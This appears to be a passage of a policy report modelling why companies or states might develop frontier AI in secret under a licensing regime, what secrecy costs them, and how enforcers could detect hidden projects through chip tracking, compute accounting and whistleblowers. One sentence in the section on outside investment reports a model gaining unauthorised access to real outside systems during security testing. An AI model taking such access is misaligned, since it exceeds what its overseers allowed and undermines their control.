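For a company, k is usually high, since a hidden model earns nothing from customers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most common reason for expecting companies to release models that can automate AI research, raised in ten interviews, was that companies depend on investors and revenue. But a company can also use a hidden model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that an internal model may be worth more than anything on public sale, and that the first company to reach transformative capabilities internally gains compounding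 advantages in research. If so, k falls as AI gets better at the company's own work.

A criminal group has a k close to zero because it never meant to advertise. The condition for secrecy then holds whenever enforcers might stop a known project and might miss a hidden one.

### What closing the tier does to B

A closed tier removes the prospect of a licence and the sales that follow, which is a large part of B for a company that could qualify under an ordinary licensing system.

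*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models ordinary licensing mathematically. A provider pays an entry fee, and each licence caps the price it can charge based on the evidence about its model. The licences must meet two conditions. A provider that breaks the standards must not be able to expect to recover the fee under any licence, so that it stays out, and every provider that meets the standards must have at least one profitable licence available. A closed tier fails the second condition because it leaves some providers that meet the standards without a profitable licence.

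Singh and colleagues assume that providers act rationally and can only enter the market or stay out, so their analysis doesn't cover operating without a licence. That omission matters most for an excluded developer when compliance brings little benefit. The only combination in the table that produced compliance was a strong response with better detection. If B falls from 2 to 0 in that case, a covert project is still worth 0.28 and becomes the best option. To restore compliance, the enforcers would have to discover about 73% of secret projects in time instead of 52%. A licensing body can therefore encourage compliance by offering access as well as by inspecting more.

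B stays above zero for some actors outside the tier. A company that mainly wants to use frontier AI may be content to rent it, as a firm in Singapore could have done under the AI Diffusion Rule. A firm that wanted to sell its own frontier model would have gained much less from complying.

### Fear, prestige and divided governments

The comparison can include a state's fear of a rival if B is allowed to be negative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that fears a rival with a decisive advantage in AI would override its sovereignty, and that might start a war to prevent this. Suppose compliance is worth −3 to such a state, and r is still 0.8. Open development, at −2, is now better than complying. Detection alone cannot change that, because if the enforcers discovered every secret project, the state would build in the open. It would take a heavier penalty, a more reliable response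 or some reassurance about the rival to make the state comply.

Fear also makes a state's payoff from complying depend on what the other state does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which it remains an equilibrium for both states to race, even where a monitored agreement could also hold.

Prestige makes secrecy less attractive. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) argued that a weapon can symbolise a state's modernity and identity as well as defend it, but a secret weapon can't win public admiration. If 4 of the 10 units of V came from that admiration, secrecy would destroy 7 units instead of 3, and k would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. With strong response and weak detection, the covert payoff would drop from 3.16 to 0.44, and the state would prefer to comply.

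A government can limit this loss of prestige by hiding the work and publicising the result. A very small group prepared India's nuclear test of May 1974 in secret, and the government then announced it. According to Sagan, 90% of the literate adults who had heard of the test said they were proud of it, and public support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rose by a third within a month. A state loses much less prestige by hiding its AI system if it expects to reveal it later.

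The Indian case also casts doubt on treating a government as a single decision-maker. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Shastri opposed an Indian arsenal, partly because of an estimated cost of $42–84 million. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating nuclear material. The commission's next head halted preparations for a test. After he died in 1971, scientists who favoured the bomb lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and she approved it. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister 48 hours before.

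Sagan concedes that no firm evidence shows why Gandhi agreed. But India was unprepared when Canada immediately cut off nuclear assistance, which suggests that the decision-makers had given little thought to L. In an AI programme, too, the relevant V and L may be those of a laboratory director or a faction, who would enjoy the success and leave other ministries to deal with the sanctions. The decision model can still describe that faction's choice, although it cannot predict which faction will win.

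### Misjudged odds

Developers act on their own estimate of d, which may be badly wrong. Suppose enforcers would discover 70% of secret projects but a developer believes the figure is 40%. With a strong response, the developer expects hiding to be worth 3.16, when its true expected value is 0.28, less than that of complying. Detection then fails to deter the project, even though enforcers will probably stop it.

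Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) extended Becker's theory to offenders of this kind. Their "sophisticates" know how much effort the authorities put into enforcement, while "naïves" hold a fixed belief about it unless the authorities reveal the true level. If most offenders are naïve, the authorities do best by making little effort and letting people overestimate it. Otherwise they should make a large effort and publicise it. A regime that relies on inspections for deterrence must make them credible to would-be cheats, even if it keeps the exact methods secret.

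Enforcers can also misjudge what a state is doing. Bas and Coe model a state that may be developing nuclear weapons and a second state that observes its progress imperfectly. The second state may, by chance, miss a successful programme or start a preventive war by mistake. Because a state that obeys the rules could still be attacked, frequent false alarms would lower B and make cheating relatively more attractive.

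### Whether licensing can bind people who mean harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, point out that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement and train a model anyway. A government would therefore have to monitor data centres, which would get harder every year as better hardware and algorithms made any given capability cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train.

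Because the know-how is already widespread, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that many people will eventually be able to afford a given capability. They think policing so many people would require "draconian" surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation, so licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". It would also concentrate the industry, and thousands of applications built on one company's model would share its security flaws.

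In the decision model, a licence requirement alone changes none of the payoffs for a group that never wanted approval. Only monitoring changes d, and it becomes less effective as training costs fall. This is a strong objection to a licence meant to keep a fixed capability out of dangerous hands permanently. It is a weaker objection to licensing frontier models, where costs have risen. *Certified Safe* (2024) puts the largest investment in training a model at $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024. A licence could keep most malicious groups from the newest models without keeping them from older ones. The value of this delay depends on how dangerous the older models are and what defenders can do before those groups can build the newer ones.

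Commercial developers have an added reason to comply, because they need the regulator to approve their future models. *Certified Safe*, which proposes that developers seek approval before training and again before deployment, borrows a point about the drug industry. New drugs earn more than old ones, so manufacturers need a steady stream of approvals to stay profitable, which gives them good reason to behave well. AI models go out of date even faster. A company caught cheating might face slower and stricter reviews, and could soon fall far behind. In the decision model, future approvals make B large, and the prospect of losing them adds to L. With B at 6, a company would comply in the case of strong response and weak detection, because hiding would yield only 3.16.

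*Certified Safe* concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would tempt companies to evade the rules, but its own examples show that companies sometimes do. Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while regulators were certifying its 737 MAX. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing may have risked this because aircraft makers need new approvals less often. That explanation works less well for Volkswagen, since carmakers need approval for new models too.

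A company may be most likely to cheat after training. *Certified Safe* describes unauthorised training as fairly easy to prevent, because it takes so much computing power, and secret use inside the company as much harder to prevent. A company could complete a supervised training run, copy the model and have its engineers use it before receiving approval, and it would be most tempted to do so when the model was most valuable.

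The argument from future approvals also depends on the company having some chance of getting them. A closed tier denies excluded companies a licence however well they behave, so a regulator can't deter them by threatening to refuse one, though it can still threaten their other business.

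## What secrecy costs an AI developer

The decision model uses an invented figure of 0.3 for k, the share of a capability's value that secrecy destroys. Nobody can measure k directly, because a hidden AI project publishes no accounts. But developers that operate publicly report what they earn, raise and spend, and these figures show how much money a hidden competitor would have to do without.

### Customers and revenue

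A developer that keeps its AI secret stays out of a market in which Anthropic and OpenAI together took in roughly $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported about $17 billion of that, and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The total is only a rough guide because the two companies have counted revenue differently. Anthropic launched its Claude models in early 2023, and its revenue grew from $41 million that year to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which takes the figures from the company's prospectus. Auditors must check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the half-year ones, and Anthropic's third-quarter figure is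 also unaudited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a later figure for OpenAI, which is unaudited too and projects a recent pace over twelve months.

A hidden company would lose less profit than these figures suggest, because it would also avoid the cost of serving customers. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But revenue helps pay for research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a little over half of its revenue. Without customers, it would have had to raise the part spent on developing models from investors.

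The lost revenue also grows with time. A start-up that hid its first model might give up only tens of millions of dollars in the first year, as Anthropic would have if it had hidden Claude in 2023. Two years later, Anthropic's revenue was more than a hundred times larger.

Selling secretly to a few trusted customers would recover only part of the lost revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its total revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A secret developer with only five customers of that size would still lose about three-quarters of the revenue, and any of the five could expose it.

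### Outside investment

Investors paid $107.3 billion for Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The public offering brought in $81.3 billion, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought the rest privately. About $1.9 billion of the total went to founders selling their own shares, based on the share price and numbers in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

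To sell its shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus of more than 300 pages. About 94 of them cover risks, and the company disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. A company could hardly publish such a document about an illegal project. It could approach a few wealthy backers in private, but frontier AI now requires more money than even very profitable companies can provide on their own. The Business Standard editorial *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

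### Chips, power and staff

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital investment that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make in 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. These are company forecasts, not audited spending, and some of the money goes to things other than AI.

A hidden developer would have to buy computing capacity in the same market as four of the world's largest companies, though it would not have to match their combined spending. Even the largest open buyers already have to wait. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers of computing capacity when its spending fell short of analysts' predictions. Open buyers can secure supplies years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts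 Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A hidden buyer cannot sign such contracts in its own name, so it would probably pay more, wait longer or make do with older chips. How much more it would pay can only be estimated by reasoning, because the open market gives no price for secrecy.

Unlike lost sales, higher prices cost the developer money even if enforcers later stop the project. This extra spending, C, reduces the covert payoff by the same amount. With strong response and weak detection, a covert project was worth 3.16 and compliance 2, so the developer would comply if C exceeded 1.16, which is less than an eighth of the capability's value.

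Staff are scarce too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. A hidden project has to recruit from this group without advertising, and anyone who turns down an offer may still have learned that the project exists. Some would refuse on principle. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, if they felt it was not living up to its values.

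Secrecy also slows down the people who do join. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists measures that would protect a valuable internal model from theft, including computers isolated from the internet and strict limits on who can use the model. These measures require a large investment and delay the model's use. A project hiding from enforcers would need many of the same precautions.

### Users and outside critics

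Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all find faults in a public model, and companies often fix faults once they become visible. A developer working in secret has only its own staff to find them. Customers also provide evidence of how a model is misused. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. A developer with no customers avoids that misuse but learns nothing about how outsiders would try to abuse its model. No one has estimated the value of this lost information.

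### Companies and states

A company that develops AI in secret loses most of these things at once. A state can fund the work from its budget without raising money from investors, and it may want frontier AI for intelligence, cyber operations or weapons research that it would never make public.

Suppose a capability is worth 10 units to both a company and a state. The company expects 8 of those units from sales, which secrecy would rule out, and 2 from internal use, so its k is 0.8. The state would lose only 1 unit to secrecy, so its k is 0.1. With strong response and weak detection, and L still at 5, a covert project is worth −0.24 to the company and 4.52 to the state. If compliance is worth 2 to both, the company does better by complying, while the state does better by hiding its project. Compliance becomes the better choice when k is above about 0.47. These splits are invented, but they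 show why the same detection system could deter a company but not a government.

The state still needs a great deal of money. Anthropic's $8.9 billion for half a year gives a rough idea of one frontier developer's computing bill, including the cost of serving its customers, but it is little guide to what any real secret programme costs. A state without a large cloud industry would have to build the data centres first.

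| What a hidden project gives up | Company | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Most of the value, unless it can use the capability itself | Little, if the purpose is military or intelligence work | Companies report revenue; the split between sales and other uses is reasoned |
| Outside investment | Share sales and most large private funding | Little, while taxes can cover the bill | Companies report sums raised; the state's position is reasoned |
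| Chips and power | Long contracts in its own name | Open purchase of foreign chips; domestic power is easier to arrange | Companies report spending; the extra cost of hiding is reasoned |
| Staff | Open hiring | Most foreign recruits | Researchers have estimated the pool; the loss is reasoned |
| Feedback and outside testing | Users, researchers and independent testers | The same, except for testers inside government | Reasoned |

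### Hiding a capability inside a known company

A developer can also operate publicly and conceal only what its best system can do. It can keep selling other models, raising money and buying chips while its staff use the hidden model for their own work.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT, examines how much regulators would learn about such a model under four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. None of the four is a closed licensing regime. They are the European Union's AI Act, together with its code of practice for general-purpose models; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.

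The study finds a gap in the rules, which often leave it unclear whether they cover internal use. The two state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The federal bill would require developers to hand over information on request, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, defined as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a model used only internally. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal use of frontier models, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

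Assessing a model only at a single point in time creates another gap. Regulators usually expect a company to test a finished version and then release it, but an internal model may never have a finished version. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. Both state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but let the company decide which changes need earlier disclosure.

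The remaining gap is that regulators know less than developers. A regulator may have the power to demand a model's weights and training data, but it must first know that the model exists. New York will require large developers to register, so officials will know who they are but not what models they run internally. Under both state laws, the regulator receives the company's summary of its risk assessment but not the underlying test data, and has no independent way to check the summary. In Europe, detailed reports on a model's capabilities are required only if the company places it on the market.

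The study analyses legal texts and shows how little a regulator would see if a licensing regime relied on similar reporting. It doesn't document a company hiding a capability, and under most of these rules a company that kept a model to itself might not be breaking any law.

This kind of concealment costs the developer much less than a hidden laboratory would. It loses only the revenue the withheld model would have earned. An excluded company could hide its work in a similar way, by running a lawful business below a compute threshold and using its data centres for one larger, undeclared training run. Outsiders expect such a company to have chips, engineers and a large electricity bill, so these are weaker evidence of secret development than they would be at an unknown site.

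An AI developer that withholds its best model might lose customers to competitors with more appealing models. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to around 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links this partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed people, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

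Internal use could make up for that. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If internal use were worth 6 of the 10 units in the earlier example instead of 2, k would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The covert payoff would be 2.48, and the developer would prefer hiding to complying.

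### What makes secrecy cheaper over time

A hidden team can read published research without contributing any. A closed AI regime introduced now could restrict new papers, but it could not recall those already published. Secrecy about the atomic bomb had the same limit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that physicists had discovered the underlying science openly over the preceding decades, and began to withhold results themselves before the government imposed secrecy. By then, much of the knowledge was already public.

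A hidden project can skip some training by starting from an open-weight model that another developer paid to train. It can improve the model without asking that developer for access. How much training it skips depends on how close the best open-weight model is to the frontier.

The computing power needed for a given capability is also falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If that continued for five years, the computing power needed for the same performance would fall about 140-fold, with a range of about 25-fold to 2,600-fold across the interval. At the central rate, a model as good as GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, would need about 1.4×10²³ FLOP in 2028. Five H100s running at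 their theoretical maximum speed could do that in a year. The 2028 figure is an extrapolation, and Kembery warns that progress may hit unknown ceilings.

Some of this efficiency comes from training on text written by larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5, and they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. An excluded developer that could rent a licensed company's model might use it to produce training material in the same way.

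If AI systems took over much of the research and engineering, a secret project would need to recruit fewer people, and fewer people might reveal it. This is a forecast, and the project would still need chips to run those systems.

All four trends make it cheaper to build a given level of capability in secret. But keeping up with the frontier is getting more expensive. By Fitzgerald's count, the four large technology companies spent 84% more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A small hidden project could therefore reproduce older models more easily and still fall further behind the newest ones.

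### Accidents and outside testing

An open developer can tell the authorities when something goes wrong, but a covert developer that did so would reveal its project. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The decision model gives a rough idea of how strongly this discourages reporting. With strong response, weak detection and k at 0.3, a covert project is worth 3.16 to its developer and an openly known one −2. Reporting an incident would reveal the project, so the developer would lose 5.16. It would therefore stay silent about any accident whose expected harm to itself was less than that, however much the accident might harm others. Its silence would also prevent other developers from learning from the accident.

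A developer cannot have an independent laboratory test its model without revealing that the model exists, and a government tester may work for the authority that banned it. The developer can hire people under strict confidentiality or test the model itself, but no outsider is then free to contradict its conclusions. Employees may be the only source of warnings, and Kwon and Casper point out that whistleblowers must recognise a problem and risk their careers even where the law protects them. California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while New York's law has no such protections.

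These consequences are inferred from the developer's incentives and the text of the laws. No one has measured an accident rate for secret AI projects to compare with that of open ones, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk from secret projects as an open research question. Secrecy may prevent some harm, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they can't access. A state may also have its own capable testers with security clearances. But developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones, including versions trained to comply with any request, and let them access company code and launch training runs. A mistake in a hidden project could therefore involve a less restricted model, with fewer outsiders able to help contain it.

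## What outsiders can detect

In the decision model, d is the chance that enforcers discover a secret project in time. Nobody has measured d for AI, but researchers have listed the evidence a hidden project would leave, and a few have guessed how much of it enforcers could collect.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) gives an early list of ten verification methods, grouped into three classes by what the suspected state has to allow. Satellite images and customs data require little or no cooperation from that state, while inspections require its consent. The remaining methods depend on rules about the hardware, such as a requirement that chips report their location.

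*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what states could check even if a rival was determined to cheat. It is a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and it draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors have to confirm that a state used its declared computing power as it claimed, and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing power, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. An excluded developer that hides its work declares only part of its computing power or none at all, so the search for undeclared computing power matters most in its case.

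### Chip production and sales

AI chips come from very few places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and one of its researchers describes the chip supply chain in a post answering the objection that countries would cheat. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most of these chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could install cameras in the plants, count components at successive stages of production, and check what happens to defective parts.

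Counting chips at the factory requires permission from the governments of the countries where the factories are, most of which are American allies. The suspect has no say unless it owns a plant. But the count misses chips made before it began and chips from plants that don't take part, and China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

Once a chip has left the factory, enforcers depend on the seller's records and on the honesty of whoever handles it next. American chip controls give some idea of how much diversion can be detected this way. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6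 million. Outsiders have therefore documented about 45% of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, less than a fifth at the top of the range, and practically all of it at the bottom.

This is the closest thing to an observed detection rate for AI hardware, but it should not be used directly as d in the model. The undetected part is Epoch's own estimate. Prosecutors and reporters often learn of a shipment only after it has arrived, which may be too late to stop anything. Evidence that chips went missing also doesn't show who is running them or for what purpose, and ordinary businesses may be using many of the smuggled chips.

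### How many chips might escape a count

The MIRI researcher thinks a well-run agreement could find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. He writes that "nobody knows" how many would be missed, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, and neither figure is based on a calculation. He expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

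Even the low figure is enough for a serious project by past standards. Running 10,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their theoretical speed would perform about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, which is six times the compute used to train GPT-4 and slightly above the usual 10²⁶ threshold for extra scrutiny. Whether such a project is dangerous depends on how far frontier AI has advanced by then.

A larger figure comes from *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. The group modelled how much computing power China could hide without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting chips a year before such a deal and the United States carried out its own side competently. A discussion of the plan quotes the result as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval).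 A reader there gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply pointed out that this is "before accounting for detection".

That reply seems to contradict the condition that the United States has no unambiguous evidence. The most likely explanation is that the estimate covers only the diversion of the chips, so enforcers might still find the project while it was running. If so, 1.5 million is the size of a project at its start, and the number that could stay hidden through years of searching is lower.

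The hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents in *Plan A*'s scenario is three times the top of the MIRI range, mostly because the scenario has a very large world stock at the time of the deal. If 1.5 million is at most 1.4% of the world stock, the total must be more than 100 million. Epoch's estimates imply that China had only about two million at the end of 2025. The hidden share is therefore more useful than the absolute number. *Plan A* says that its forecasters disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

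Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a slightly different number. Its author, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, says the forecasters expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres that would be hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity, and the others could be traced through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The untraced 1.5% is just above the top of the quoted range, so he may have rounded a pessimistic case.

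All these estimates assume that the two governments start with a reasonably honest count. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the governments would still have to trust each other's opening declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. This is a fair objection to the 98.5% figure, because the percentage of chips traced means little if the governments don't agree on the initial total.

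### Large data centres and their electricity

Few activities concentrate hardware the way a frontier training run does. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling, and 500,000 draw up to 350 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Newer chips do more work per watt, so an equivalent cluster built today would draw less, but half a million H100-equivalents would still need substations, cooling plant and a lot of construction.

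Satellites can photograph a data center's buildings and cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Electricity records are often more informative, but they belong to the grid operator, and a foreign government can seldom demand them. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could copy this clause, but it would not bind states outside the agreement.

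Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a useful supplement to their six main methods, but less robust. An image of a large building with a heavy power supply suggests computing, but it does not show whether the computers are used for a forbidden training run or a company's payroll system. Images also help little with smaller sites, since plenty of factories use 7 megawatts. A satellite search would therefore almost certainly find a gigawatt site, but it would become unreliable at some size between that and a few thousand chips. No published study gives that size.

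### Computing time that nobody can account for

In a declared data centre, inspectors can look for unreported work by comparing what the chips could have done with what the owner reports. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Sensors such as power meters show how hard the chips were running, and trusted computers rerun samples of the reported work to check that it was real.

A site with 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their theoretical speed would perform about 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner reported jobs totaling only 5×10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector would want to know what explained the gap of 1.2×10²⁵, which is more than half of the computing used to train GPT-4.

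But the 40% is the inspector's assumption. If the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 45%, the site's total is between 5.4×10²⁵ and 7×10²⁵, and the missing amount is anywhere from a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-4 to all of it. The absolute margin of error grows with the size of the site. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better models of how efficiently a given cluster should run.

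Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to check what chips are doing. Security features on the chips could keep a confidential log of their activity. This would leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifying state would have to trust chips that its rival may have supplied. Alternatively, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through and compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add such devices to existing hardware, though the strongest versions would need redesigned parts. Baker and colleagues think each approach could work, but they expect that a determined state could get around all of them until researchers make substantial progress.

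All these methods need the consent of the data centre's owner and its government. Either may hesitate even with nothing to hide, because the equipment that checks a training run sits close to the model's code and data. Friedman also says the parties must trust each other not to use inspections for spying. However good the accounting becomes, it covers only chips that someone has declared.

### Money and purchases

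Buying tens of thousands of chips costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and the payments leave records with banks, sellers and landlords. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms, suggests that intelligence agencies use financial information to look for chip rentals and hiring. Because banks have to supply this information, the method works best when money crosses a border or passes through a bank that the enforcing government can regulate. Spending within a state's own budget may never cross a border or pass through such a bank.

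Some buyers seek controlled chips openly. Costello (2026) reports that WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records concerning advanced Nvidia chips and identified 374 companies and institutions involved in the trade. Many of the notices named the controlled products and appeared on official procurement channels, where anyone could read them.

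The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 processors and listings for individual cards averaged 400, which would imply around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock to attract buyers.

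Neither search required permission. The searches also show that public records are weak evidence of secrecy, because a buyer that advertises for banned chips is breaking foreign law openly. By this report's definitions, much of this was open development, or at least open purchasing. A laboratory that feared discovery would not have published the notice, so the records cannot show how many such laboratories exist.

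### People

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists eight mechanisms against covert projects and ranks whistleblowers first. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who wrote the paper, ranked them informally by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which satellite images cannot. They don't need anyone else's permission to come forward, but they do need a safe way to make contact.

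Baker and colleagues also like whistleblower programmes because they are simple and need no new technology, but call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. To use invented numbers, if 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The chance falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting. A government that picks its staff for loyalty could plausibly get the individual chance that low. Assuming independence makes these figures a little too high, because colleagues who share a workplace and a cause tend to stay silent together.

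Interviews could reveal more than people volunteer. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an AI researcher's own government might sit in on the interview to prevent abuse, but a witness is unlikely to expose a state project in front of a state official. Better lie detection would help, and AI Futures Project lists it among the technologies it most wants developed faster. The polygraph is not good enough. American intelligence agencies require it for their staff, but the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that there was no established scientific case for using it as a screening tool.

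Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and watch known experts without the suspected state's permission. But Baker and colleagues point out that third parties can't easily check this kind of evidence, so a government may be certain about a hidden project and still fail to persuade its allies.

Outsiders might have to watch only the few hundred experts thought critical to frontier development, but the MIRI researcher also cites much wider groups: about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, around a million employees of the relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI. He guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would still improve at about a third of their present rate. That would be substantial progress even though the method had supposedly succeeded. His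 estimate also assumes that nobody trains replacements for the 500.

AI systems that do research themselves would weaken all of these methods because fewer people would know about a project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that governments could compensate by monitoring AI systems far more intrusively than they could ethically monitor people.

### Research

A research project can need very little computing power. Barnett (2025), whose work the same catalogue reports, estimated how much it took to develop algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s draw less than 6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would reach 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. Training GPT-4 took 20,000 times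 as much computation.

Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", meaning that he knows of no method that could reliably find every one in the world. MIRI applies a higher cut-off to the same data and reports that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less capacity than 16 H100s, so chip controls alone, even thorough ones, would block only around a third of such research. These estimates come from a small and early body of evidence, and they cover only ideas that worked. Nobody has counted the failed experiments that came before them, and including those would raise the estimates of the computing capacity needed.

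Enforcers could be very good at finding training runs but almost unable to detect research. A frontier run needs thousands of chips together for months, so it shows up in sales records, power use, spending and staff numbers, whereas an experiment on eight chips shows up in none of these. The research can still be harmful, because each improvement lowers the computing power that a later run will need, leaving enforcers with a smaller run to find.

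A hidden team must eventually test its ideas on something closer to frontier hardware, though, to learn whether they work at the frontier. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found, in a 2025 study that Scher cites, that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales.

MIRI proposes to detect forbidden research by monitoring training runs. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP on monitored chips would have to report the run and submit the code. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would then check whether the code used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The threshold is usefully low, at 1/2,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. But about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's data never reached 10²²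 FLOP, and a team with its own unmonitored chips could exceed the threshold without reporting the run.

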